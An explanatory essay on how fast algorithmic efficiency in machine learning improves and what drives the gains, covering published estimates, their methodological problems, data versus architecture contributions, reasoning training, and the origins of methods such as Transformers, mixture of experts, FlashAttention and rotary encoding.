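# What drives algorithmic efficiency gains in machine learning, and who benefits from them

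## What is an algorithmic efficiency gain, and how fast do the gains arrive?

In machine learning, developers build software by training a mathematical model instead of writing out rules. The model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program adjusts them until the model does well on a large collection of examples. Training takes a great deal of computation, and since about 2012 developers have improved their systems largely by paying for more of it, on more and faster chips. Over the same period, researchers have also found better network designs, training procedures and data, which let a model improve more with each operation. An algorithmic efficiency gain is a reduction, not due to better hardware, in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

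The name is a little misleading, since much of the improvement may come from data rather than algorithms in the strict sense. For that reason, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the term "software progress" instead.

### Compute, loss and benchmarks

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. By early 2024 the largest language models took about 10²⁵, some twenty million times as much. For language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 10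 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

"A fixed level of performance" is commonly measured in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to picking at random among 20 equally likely tokens.

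Loss is smooth and easy to compare, but it doesn't directly measure what users want from a model. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score, come closer. But once the best models score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks reach that point within years or even months. This makes it awkward to measure a long-run rate, which requires following one benchmark for a decade.

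### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C. If a new method reaches the same level with C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of the new method.

Suppose the old method reaches a loss of 2.5 after 10²⁴ FLOP, and the new one reaches it after 2.5 × 10²³. The new method needs a quarter of the compute, so f(10²⁴) = 4. A developer can use less compute to reach the same loss, or use the full 10²⁴ FLOP and get a better model. If the gain is still fourfold at that higher level of performance, the better model matches what the old method would have produced with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure is the developer's effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A developer who also triples its physical compute therefore has twelve times the effective compute it started with.

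The "if" in that example matters, because f need not be the same number everywhere. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute: a·C^(−p) under the old method and b·C^(−q) under the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the saving gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q).

When p equals q, the exponent on C is zero, so the gain is constant, or scale-invariant, and a graph of loss against compute on logarithmic axes shows two parallel lines. When q is larger than p, the new line is steeper and the gain is scale-dependent, growing with compute. Even a slight difference in slope can matter a lot. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.06, the exponent is one sixth, so every millionfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. A method that saves a factor of 2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP would then save a factor of 20 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

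Layer normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, helped consistently across model sizes in the review behind Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Other gains grow with model size, such as the gain from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, calculated that the rule saves a factor of 1.75 in compute at the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and a factor of 4 at the size of PaLM, a far larger model from 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that scale-invariant gains make up a small part of the total.

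### Following the cheapest route to a fixed level

The most direct way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this at OpenAI for image recognition. They took open-source versions of popular classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, reached it with 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass used half as much compute. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At the rate of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb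 for chips, hardware efficiency would have improved about 11-fold over the same period.

This method has the advantage of assuming no formula, but its results vary a lot with choices that look minor. If AlexNet's makers had stopped after 62 of their 90 training passes, which would have lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain. When they smoothed the schedule for reducing the size of adjustments during training, the measured efficiency of newer models often rose two- to fourfold. Results also depend on the task. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold gain in only three years.

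The choice of performance target matters most. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the pace of progress in the AlexNet study could vary about tenfold depending on how hard the target is. Old methods can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, so the new methods appear to save little. They might need an impractical amount of compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress. A harder target corresponds to a larger C in f(C).

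Sparse data makes the rate of gain even harder to estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that naively extrapolating from this pair gives an efficiency gain of 5¹² a year, or more than 200-million-fold.

The 44-fold figure also leaves out any compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods, because measurement begins only once some system has reached the target performance. Hernandez and Brown suspected that this omitted gain was larger than the one they measured.

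### Fitting a model to many systems

The alternative is to collect data on many systems, fit an equation that links performance to compute, data and date, and use the fit to estimate how much of the improvement to attribute to date. Erdil and Besiroglu applied this method to image classifiers and found that compute requirements halve every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The fit in effect averages over performance targets, so the result doesn't depend on any single one. However, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (Ho, 2024) explains that the method needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

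Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then did the same for language models. They started from a standard scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Next they replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the calendar year. A model from 2020 with a billion parameters then counts as if it were a somewhat larger model from 2015. The fit shows how many months of progress are worth a doubling of N or of D, and because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up to a rate for compute.

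They fitted around 90 variants of the equation to about 231 models, using published and new results on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Their preferred variant gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). Pooling the ten best variants gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. As a check, they also tracked three fixed levels in the same data and got roughly similar halving times of 15, 6 and 7 months.

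The study also reports that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over those years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. The 22,000-fold total does not match the headline rate. A halving every 8.4 months compounds to about 7,400-fold over nine years, and to more than 50,000-fold over the eleven years of data, from 2012 to 2023. Both figures are given as published, but the total deserves less trust because it is an extrapolation, and no gain observed in the data was even half that size.

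Ho, Denain and colleagues measured progress with benchmarks instead of loss. Because individual benchmarks saturate, they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, where a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Models that share no benchmarks can still be compared through other models that overlap with both, much as chess players who have never met can be compared through common opponents. On this scale, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute: capability = k · log(compute) + b, where k is the capability gained per unit of log(compute) and b is the quality of the software. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

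The estimate of 6-fold a year is sensitive to the choice of data and method. The value of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies 4-fold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold because its lower k attributes more of the observed improvement to software. A plain regression on all the data gives 20-fold, and tracking fixed bands of capability gives a median of 10-fold, with individual bands ranging from 2 to 400. The estimate also assumes that gains do not vary with scale, which there was too little data to test.

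| Source | What it covers | Method | Published estimate | As a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | Least compute to a fixed level | 44-fold in total; halving every 16 months | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers on ImageNet | Fitted model | Halving every 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25) | 2.5 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, loss, 2012–2023 | Fitted model | Halving every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3); about 22,000-fold for 2014–2023 | 2.7 |
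| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models, 38 benchmarks | Fitted model | 6-fold a year (1 to 50 across model families) | 6 |

Other recent figures fall in and around this range. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated about 3-fold a year in 2025, with an interval of 2 to 40. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) put the rate at which later models catch up with earlier ones at 16- to 60-fold. The rise from 2.7 to 6 and beyond may be an acceleration, but the newer studies also measure something different, because they use benchmarks instead of loss and include some of the training done after the initial run.

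### Whitfill's objection

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assume in their equations that efficiency depends only on the date, so two labs that train a model in the same month have equally good software. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that, taken literally, this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university.

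If the differences between labs were random noise, they would do little harm. But labs choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Whitfill simplifies the equation to its data term and takes logarithms:

ln L = constant − β · ln D − β_year · (years elapsed) − β · ε.

Here ε is how far a lab's software is above the average for its year. The person fitting the equation cannot observe ε. If labs with better software also use more data, the fit attributes the software's effect to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, β_year divided by β, is too low. If labs with better software use less data, both errors are reversed.

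Software quality and dataset size could plausibly be correlated either positively or negatively. Labs that are skilled at building data pipelines are probably also skilled at algorithms, but a lab that already leads because of its methods has less reason to pay for a giant training run. Whitfill simulated the effect using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimate fell to 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and rose to 93% with a correlation of −0.5.

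Whitfill also suggests that the error may overstate progress. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study's fit puts it near 0.04. Because β is the denominator, progress could be overstated about ninefold. If that correction held for the whole estimate, a 2.7-fold yearly gain would shrink to about 12%. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and it should be treated as little more than that. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already noticed the gap and explained it differently. About 80% of their models with known compute fall in a range where rival scaling laws have similar slopes, so it is hard to distinguish one exponent from another with their data.

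The general point is harder to dismiss because it applies to almost any estimate based on observing what labs chose to do. Ho concedes that it is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. The 2025 benchmark study addresses part of it by estimating k within families of models that share one training recipe, so that software quality does not vary, but this limits the sample to twelve models. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, which would be a cleaner solution.

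### What happens after pre-training

Developers first pre-train a modern language model to predict text. They then post-train it, which includes practice on worked examples, feedback from human raters, and the reinforcement learning that produces "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 2024 study covers only pre-training. Later studies capture some post-training gains, because benchmark scores reflect them, but they cannot properly measure how fast those gains arrive. That would require figures for post-training compute over several years, and developers publish very few.

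The remaining evidence is sparse. Ho lists an estimate of 5- to 30-fold for typical individual post-training techniques, a gain of roughly 10-fold from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks, and an unexplained figure of 3-fold a year from Anthropic's safety policy. This is a large gap in the evidence, since reasoning models account for much of the recent progress.

Another problem with benchmarks is that developers may train towards them. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' results on benchmarks that leading labs report with their results on benchmarks the labs do not report. Models appeared slightly more capable on the reported benchmarks, by about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but splitting the benchmarks at random could produce a difference that large.

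Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He adds that his guess could change from day to day. He argues for "several times a year" because different methods keep giving estimates in that range and simple comparisons agree. For example, gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, far outscores GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad test of knowledge after about the same training compute, which works out to a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

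Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arrives at a lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year. He pools four published estimates that differ by an order of magnitude, and gives half the weight to the falling cost of running a trained model, a related but different quantity. "Several-fold" looks reasonable, but the estimates seem to vary too much to support any particular number. The spread matters because gains compound over time. Over three years, 2-fold a year becomes 8-fold, and 50-fold a year becomes 125,000-fold.

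### Finding a gain and benefiting from it

All of these rates describe the field as a whole. They do not show whether the improvements came from people, automated searches or AI systems doing research, or which developers benefit most from them. Inferring the answer to one of these questions from the answer to the other can be misleading.

Suppose a university group publishes a new training method, and a small lab can train with 10²³ FLOP while a large incumbent can train with 10²⁶. If the method triples effective compute at both scales, the incumbent keeps its thousandfold lead. If it multiplies effective compute by 2 at the small lab's scale and by 20 at the incumbent's, the lead grows to ten thousandfold, even though neither company developed the method. If the incumbent had found the method and kept it secret, the small lab would gain nothing until it discovered the method itself. The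 published rates of efficiency gains count only the compute used in final training runs, and leave out the experiments that came before, including the failed ones.

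## Which changes to models, data and training produced the gains?

Gains of several-fold a year are hard to explain. Ho points out that if efficiency rose 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older. Yet the two models' designs don't look that different.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from a group at MIT, is the most thorough attempt to trace the total gain to particular inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained old and new kinds of language model at a very small scale and measured how much compute each needed. They then extrapolated the differences to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute they take as the trend for notable models in 2023 (the largest runs that year used far more). The current version of the study accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers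 contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares can only be calculated on a logarithmic scale, which gives roughly 72%, 16% and 12%.

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has an "attention" step that lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The first version of the study, from 2025, attributed a 725-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and gave a total gain of 6,930-fold. Of the three factors, the revision changed only the Transformer's share, which is also the hardest to estimate.

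### Swapping parts one at a time

The MIT group began with ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to measure its contribution. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with its older form, and retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, a perplexity of 200, which is the level of a very weak model.

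| Newer method | Older method | Gain when swapped alone |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, the function each unit applies to its input | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | Layer normalization | 1.09-fold |
| Current learning rate schedules | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05-fold |
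| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67-fold |

Papers that introduce a method tend to report larger gains than these, and larger gains than later papers that include the method only for comparison.

If the gains were independent, they would multiply. Four of the changes came after the first Transformers: the unit function, the position encoding, the rescaling and the learning rate schedule. Multiplying their separate gains predicts that a Transformer with all four should be 3.55 times as efficient as one with none. When the group trained the version with none, which they call the Retro Transformer, the difference was only 1.33-fold. Including the switch from LSTMs, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

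Their explanation is that the value of each part of a network depends on the other parts. The Adam family of optimizers, for example, helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used SGD or another optimizer outside that family. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T did, so testing the engine that way would overstate the modern engine's contribution. Removing one part at a time can also understate a contribution. If two parts fix the same problem, removing either one alone barely hurts performance, so both look unimportant.

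The 2.6-fold for "everything else" is therefore small. It is close to the measured 1.33-fold gain multiplied by a 2-fold gain from mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The group based the 2-fold estimate on other papers, and it may be low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the gain from mixture of experts keeps growing with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the MIT total to nearly 12,000-fold.

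### From a difference in slope to a factor of 352

At the scale of the ablations, a decade of changes to the network and its training improved efficiency less than 10-fold. The gains can reach the thousands only if they grow with scale. The group tested whether they do by training LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no training can remove, from each model's loss and fitted a power law to the rest.

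The removable loss fell as C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. With these exponents, the modern Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The lines for the Retro Transformer and for Transformers trained with SGD were almost parallel to the modern Transformer's.

Some of the widening is visible without extrapolation. In the first version of the study, the modern Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. But the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 requires extending the fitted lines by five more orders of magnitude. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and adds that the scale dependence might itself change with scale.

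A small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.060 instead of 0.067, the saving would grow about 300-fold instead of about 90-fold over a ten-million-fold increase in compute. The current version of the MIT study gives a range for the total of 485-fold to 35,860-fold under a narrower assumption about the error in the exponents, and 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold under a wider one. The revision from 6,930 to 3,360 is minor by comparison. I think the Transformer is very likely the largest single contributor, but the size of its contribution at the frontier is close to a guess.

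The comparison also depends on how well each architecture was tuned. The field spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while the group found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and concedes that better settings might narrow the gap between the two. Better settings narrowed a similar gap for SGD, which long looked hopeless for training Transformers until researchers found that small batches and high momentum bring it within a factor of two of AdamW.

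The second factor, 3.7-fold, comes from a calculation rather than experiments. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for allocating a growing compute budget that put most of the growth into bigger models. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 corrected it by increasing model size and data about equally. The MIT group took Chinchilla's scaling law as true and calculated how much compute a developer following the Chinchilla rule would need to match the loss of one following the Kaplan rule. By their formulas, a developer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens under the Kaplan rule, and one of about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. The saving rises from about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP to about 7-fold at 10²³.

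If this account is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of inventions came from just two, whose benefits kept growing. The first version of the study illustrates this with a series of ever-larger modern Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, so developers buy more compute but invent nothing new. The models' efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but does not grow when measured against ordinary Transformers.

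The 3,360-fold total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, but both numbers are too uncertain for the gap to mean much. A co-author of the MIT study told readers online that its main results would hold even if the total had differed from earlier estimates by a factor of ten.

### Better data or better models?

The MIT experiments cannot show whether better training data explains the missing factor, because they hold the data fixed. They also measure loss, which is hard to compare across different bodies of text. A developer who replaces random web pages with worked mathematics problems may get a model that is much better at mathematics but no better at predicting random web pages. Studies that measure loss will therefore tend to attribute gains to the network, while studies that measure benchmark scores will attribute more of them to the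 data.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better data produced most of the progress of recent years. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. He writes that its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs vastly better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to training data that is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks models are tested on. He also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written examples and labels, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs as far as he could tell. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but notes that even this depends on having the right tasks.

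Millidge suggested training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with compute fixed, to see where the gains come from. A very similar experiment, published in September 2026, paired a public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each of those years. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick out useful text. The researchers trained the models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

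At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives a combined gain of about 44-fold. But when the researchers changed both at once, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The 44-fold figure is well outside their interval of 1.49 to 1.65 a year, which compounds to roughly 11- to 20-fold over the same period.

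Because of this shortfall, the credit each change gets depends on the order in which they are made. If data improves first, it contributes a 12-fold gain and the new recipes add only 1.25-fold. If the recipes improve first, they contribute 3.7-fold and data adds about 4-fold. Data contributes more in either order, but only slightly more when the recipes improve first. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale gives about 7-fold for data and a little over 2-fold for recipes.

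The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The shortfall is compatible with this, since gains that add up in benchmark points need not multiply when converted into compute. One possible reason for the shortfall is that a combination that needs little compute is compared at a very small size, where models score near chance and improvements are hard to detect.

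There are good reasons not to apply the 12-fold figure to frontier models. Data quality matters more for small models, which have little capacity, than for large ones, which can absorb mediocre text without much harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, argues that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The experiment also left out synthetic data and examples written by paid experts, which may account for much of the recent improvement. The measured gains also partly reflect how closely the training data resembles the benchmarks. The Pile, a broad collection that includes scientific papers, patents and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks consist of ordinary English prose.

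Steven Byrnes reaches a similar division, using rougher estimates, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total under 10-fold, or about 30% a year. This includes up to 3-fold from mixture of experts, under 1.5-fold from the smaller changes the MIT group examined, and perhaps 2-fold from tricks the group did not examine. He checks his account against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware, and 8-fold from data. He picked the four factors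 to fit the total, so they show little more than that his account is possible.

In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* (2026), a reader replying to Byrnes objects that the MIT group tested six methods when the field has produced more than forty. The reader estimates that Muon, a newer optimizer, is worth about 2-fold alone. A co-author answered that the MIT study covers only 2012 to mid-2023, and that Muon and many of the other methods came later. The reader also compares Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, with two open model families from 2023. Gopher matched their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with roughly a tenth of the compute, and its paper describes no method that would obviously explain this. Byrnes answers that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Both explanations fit the result,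 a common problem when comparing finished models from different labs.

### Gundlach's evidence from the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids that problem by holding the data constant. It is a public contest to train a small GPT-style model, with at most about 124 million active parameters, to a loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used the contest's records to estimate a gain of about 1.61-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30-fold in all. Gundlach had AI models estimate the number of operations behind each record, and found that nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, added about 1.1-fold over the life of the contest. However, the contest started from code that was already well optimized in 2024, so its records would not show earlier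 gains of that kind.

The speedrun's yearly rate is close to the 1.58-fold gain that Gundlach derives from the first version of the MIT study for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a match he himself finds suspiciously close. But for 2019 to 2023, when the two sources overlap, the MIT experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold. The speedrun total is also far above the 3.7-fold gain that the September experiment found for model recipes. Contestants tune everything for one model size and one target, so some of their tricks probably fail elsewhere, but the MIT experiments may also have missed real improvements.

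On data, Gundlach compares GPT-2 with Karpathy's later replications. He thinks OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. Karpathy matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For the smallest GPT-2, he needed about a tenth as many tokens as OpenAI. But OpenAI had trained repeatedly on a small dataset and probably did not balance model size against data well, so a larger dataset of the same quality would also have helped. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone, with the amount of data fixed, gave a 2- to 4-fold gain, and he concludes that how the data is used matters more than the data itself.

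Better data and better use of it together multiply Gundlach's speedrun total by about ten, to around 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. So he and Millidge disagree more about how to classify these gains than about how much data matters. Choosing how much text to use and how often to repeat it is a decision about training, and a loss-based study like the MIT one counts the Chinchilla part of that decision as an algorithmic gain. Gundlach is also more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems.

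Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises a similar accounting problem. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an earlier Google language model, with 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level of capability that another model has already reached, and Ho doubts that it explains as much of the gains at the frontier.

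### Reasoning training

Most of these breakdowns leave out reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct ones. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated its value by fitting a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the curve implies that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

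A comparison of two Claude models from Anthropic gave a similar central estimate of about 10-fold, with a range from 1 to 100. One of the models can run with or without extended thinking, so the gain can be roughly split between training and letting the model think for longer when answering. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or about 3-fold if the whole gain is 10-fold. Extended thinking also increased the length of the model's output 10- to 20-fold, so some of the compute saved in training is used up when the model runs.

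The gain is also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and performance improved little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. The estimate rests on few models and on assumptions about which model was built from which. Gains from data and gains from algorithms can't always be separated. Here, the training method needs problems with checkable answers, which are data, and those problems would have been of little use without the method.

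### Methods that make large runs possible

A compute-equivalent gain compares two training runs that both succeed, so it doesn't capture the benefit of a method that lets a run succeed at all. Several changes in the MIT ablations, including RMSNorm and the newer learning rate schedules, saved few operations but made training more stable. Stability is a convenience when training a model with 3.6 million parameters, but in a run that occupies thousands of chips for months, instability can waste the whole investment.

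Other methods leave the number of operations (FLOP) unchanged. FlashAttention reorganizes the attention calculation so that chips spend less time moving numbers to and from memory, which made some training setups about three times as fast. Techniques for splitting a model across many chips, or for reducing the memory that long texts take up, don't change the FLOP count either. The paper on the September experiment argues that such methods were the main contribution of model research between 2019 and 2025, and that its 3.7-fold figure therefore understates the value of that research.

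The savings from these methods are hard to see from outside because developers use them to train bigger models. The reply to Byrnes lists the share of the chips' theoretical speed that well-documented training runs achieved: 30% for Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000 in 2025. These figures understate what six years of engineering achieved, because coordinating 32,000 chips is far harder than running one, and without that work the share would have fallen sharply.

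Byrnes also warns of the opposite mistake. Suppose a lab gets 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of the extra communication between them, and then gets back to 60%. The lab's engineers could fairly call that a 1.5-fold improvement. But an outside analyst who includes it in algorithmic progress and also counts all the new chips at 60% has counted the same gain twice.

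## What have human researchers contributed?

Human researchers made all the large gains described so far, including the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Some of these gains began with a new idea, while others came from making an old idea practical or finding a mistake in an earlier experiment.

### Where the main ideas came from

The Transformer was designed to get rid of the LSTM's word-by-word processing, which leaves much of a modern chip idle during training. According to a footnote in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention, Noam Shazeer proposed the form of attention they used, and Niki Parmar tested many variants. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez rebuilt the shared code, which made everyone's experiments much faster. All eight authors did the work at Google. On English–German translation, the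 smaller of their two models beat the best earlier single model with about a sixth of the compute.

Mixture of experts dates back to 1991, but for a long time it saved little computing time in practice. Chips are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and when each word goes to only a few sub-networks, each sub-network gets too few words at a time to use a chip efficiently. The part of the model that chooses sub-networks also tends to keep choosing the same few, because those get the most training and so perform best. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, addressed both problems by pooling words from many chips and adding a penalty for uneven use. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, later found a way to balance the sub-networks without the penalty, described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

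FlashAttention also combined known techniques. Other groups had tried to speed up attention by approximating it, which cut the number of operations but often saved no time, because the chips were mostly waiting for data from memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computed attention exactly, in blocks small enough to fit in a chip's fastest memory, and recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them. In one test on a GPT-2 model, this raised the number of operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and computing time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

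Rotary position encoding started from a mathematical requirement. Attention compares two words by taking the dot product of two vectors, q and k. Jianlin Su wanted the result to depend on how far apart the words are, but not on where they sit in the text. If a model rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its word's position, then for positions m and n

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k),

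where R_m is the rotation for position m. Only the distance n − m remains. Su first described the method in a series of Chinese blog posts in 2021. He worked at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, according to Modular's *Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE)*. A group of open-source researchers then tested it and explained it to English readers in EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*.

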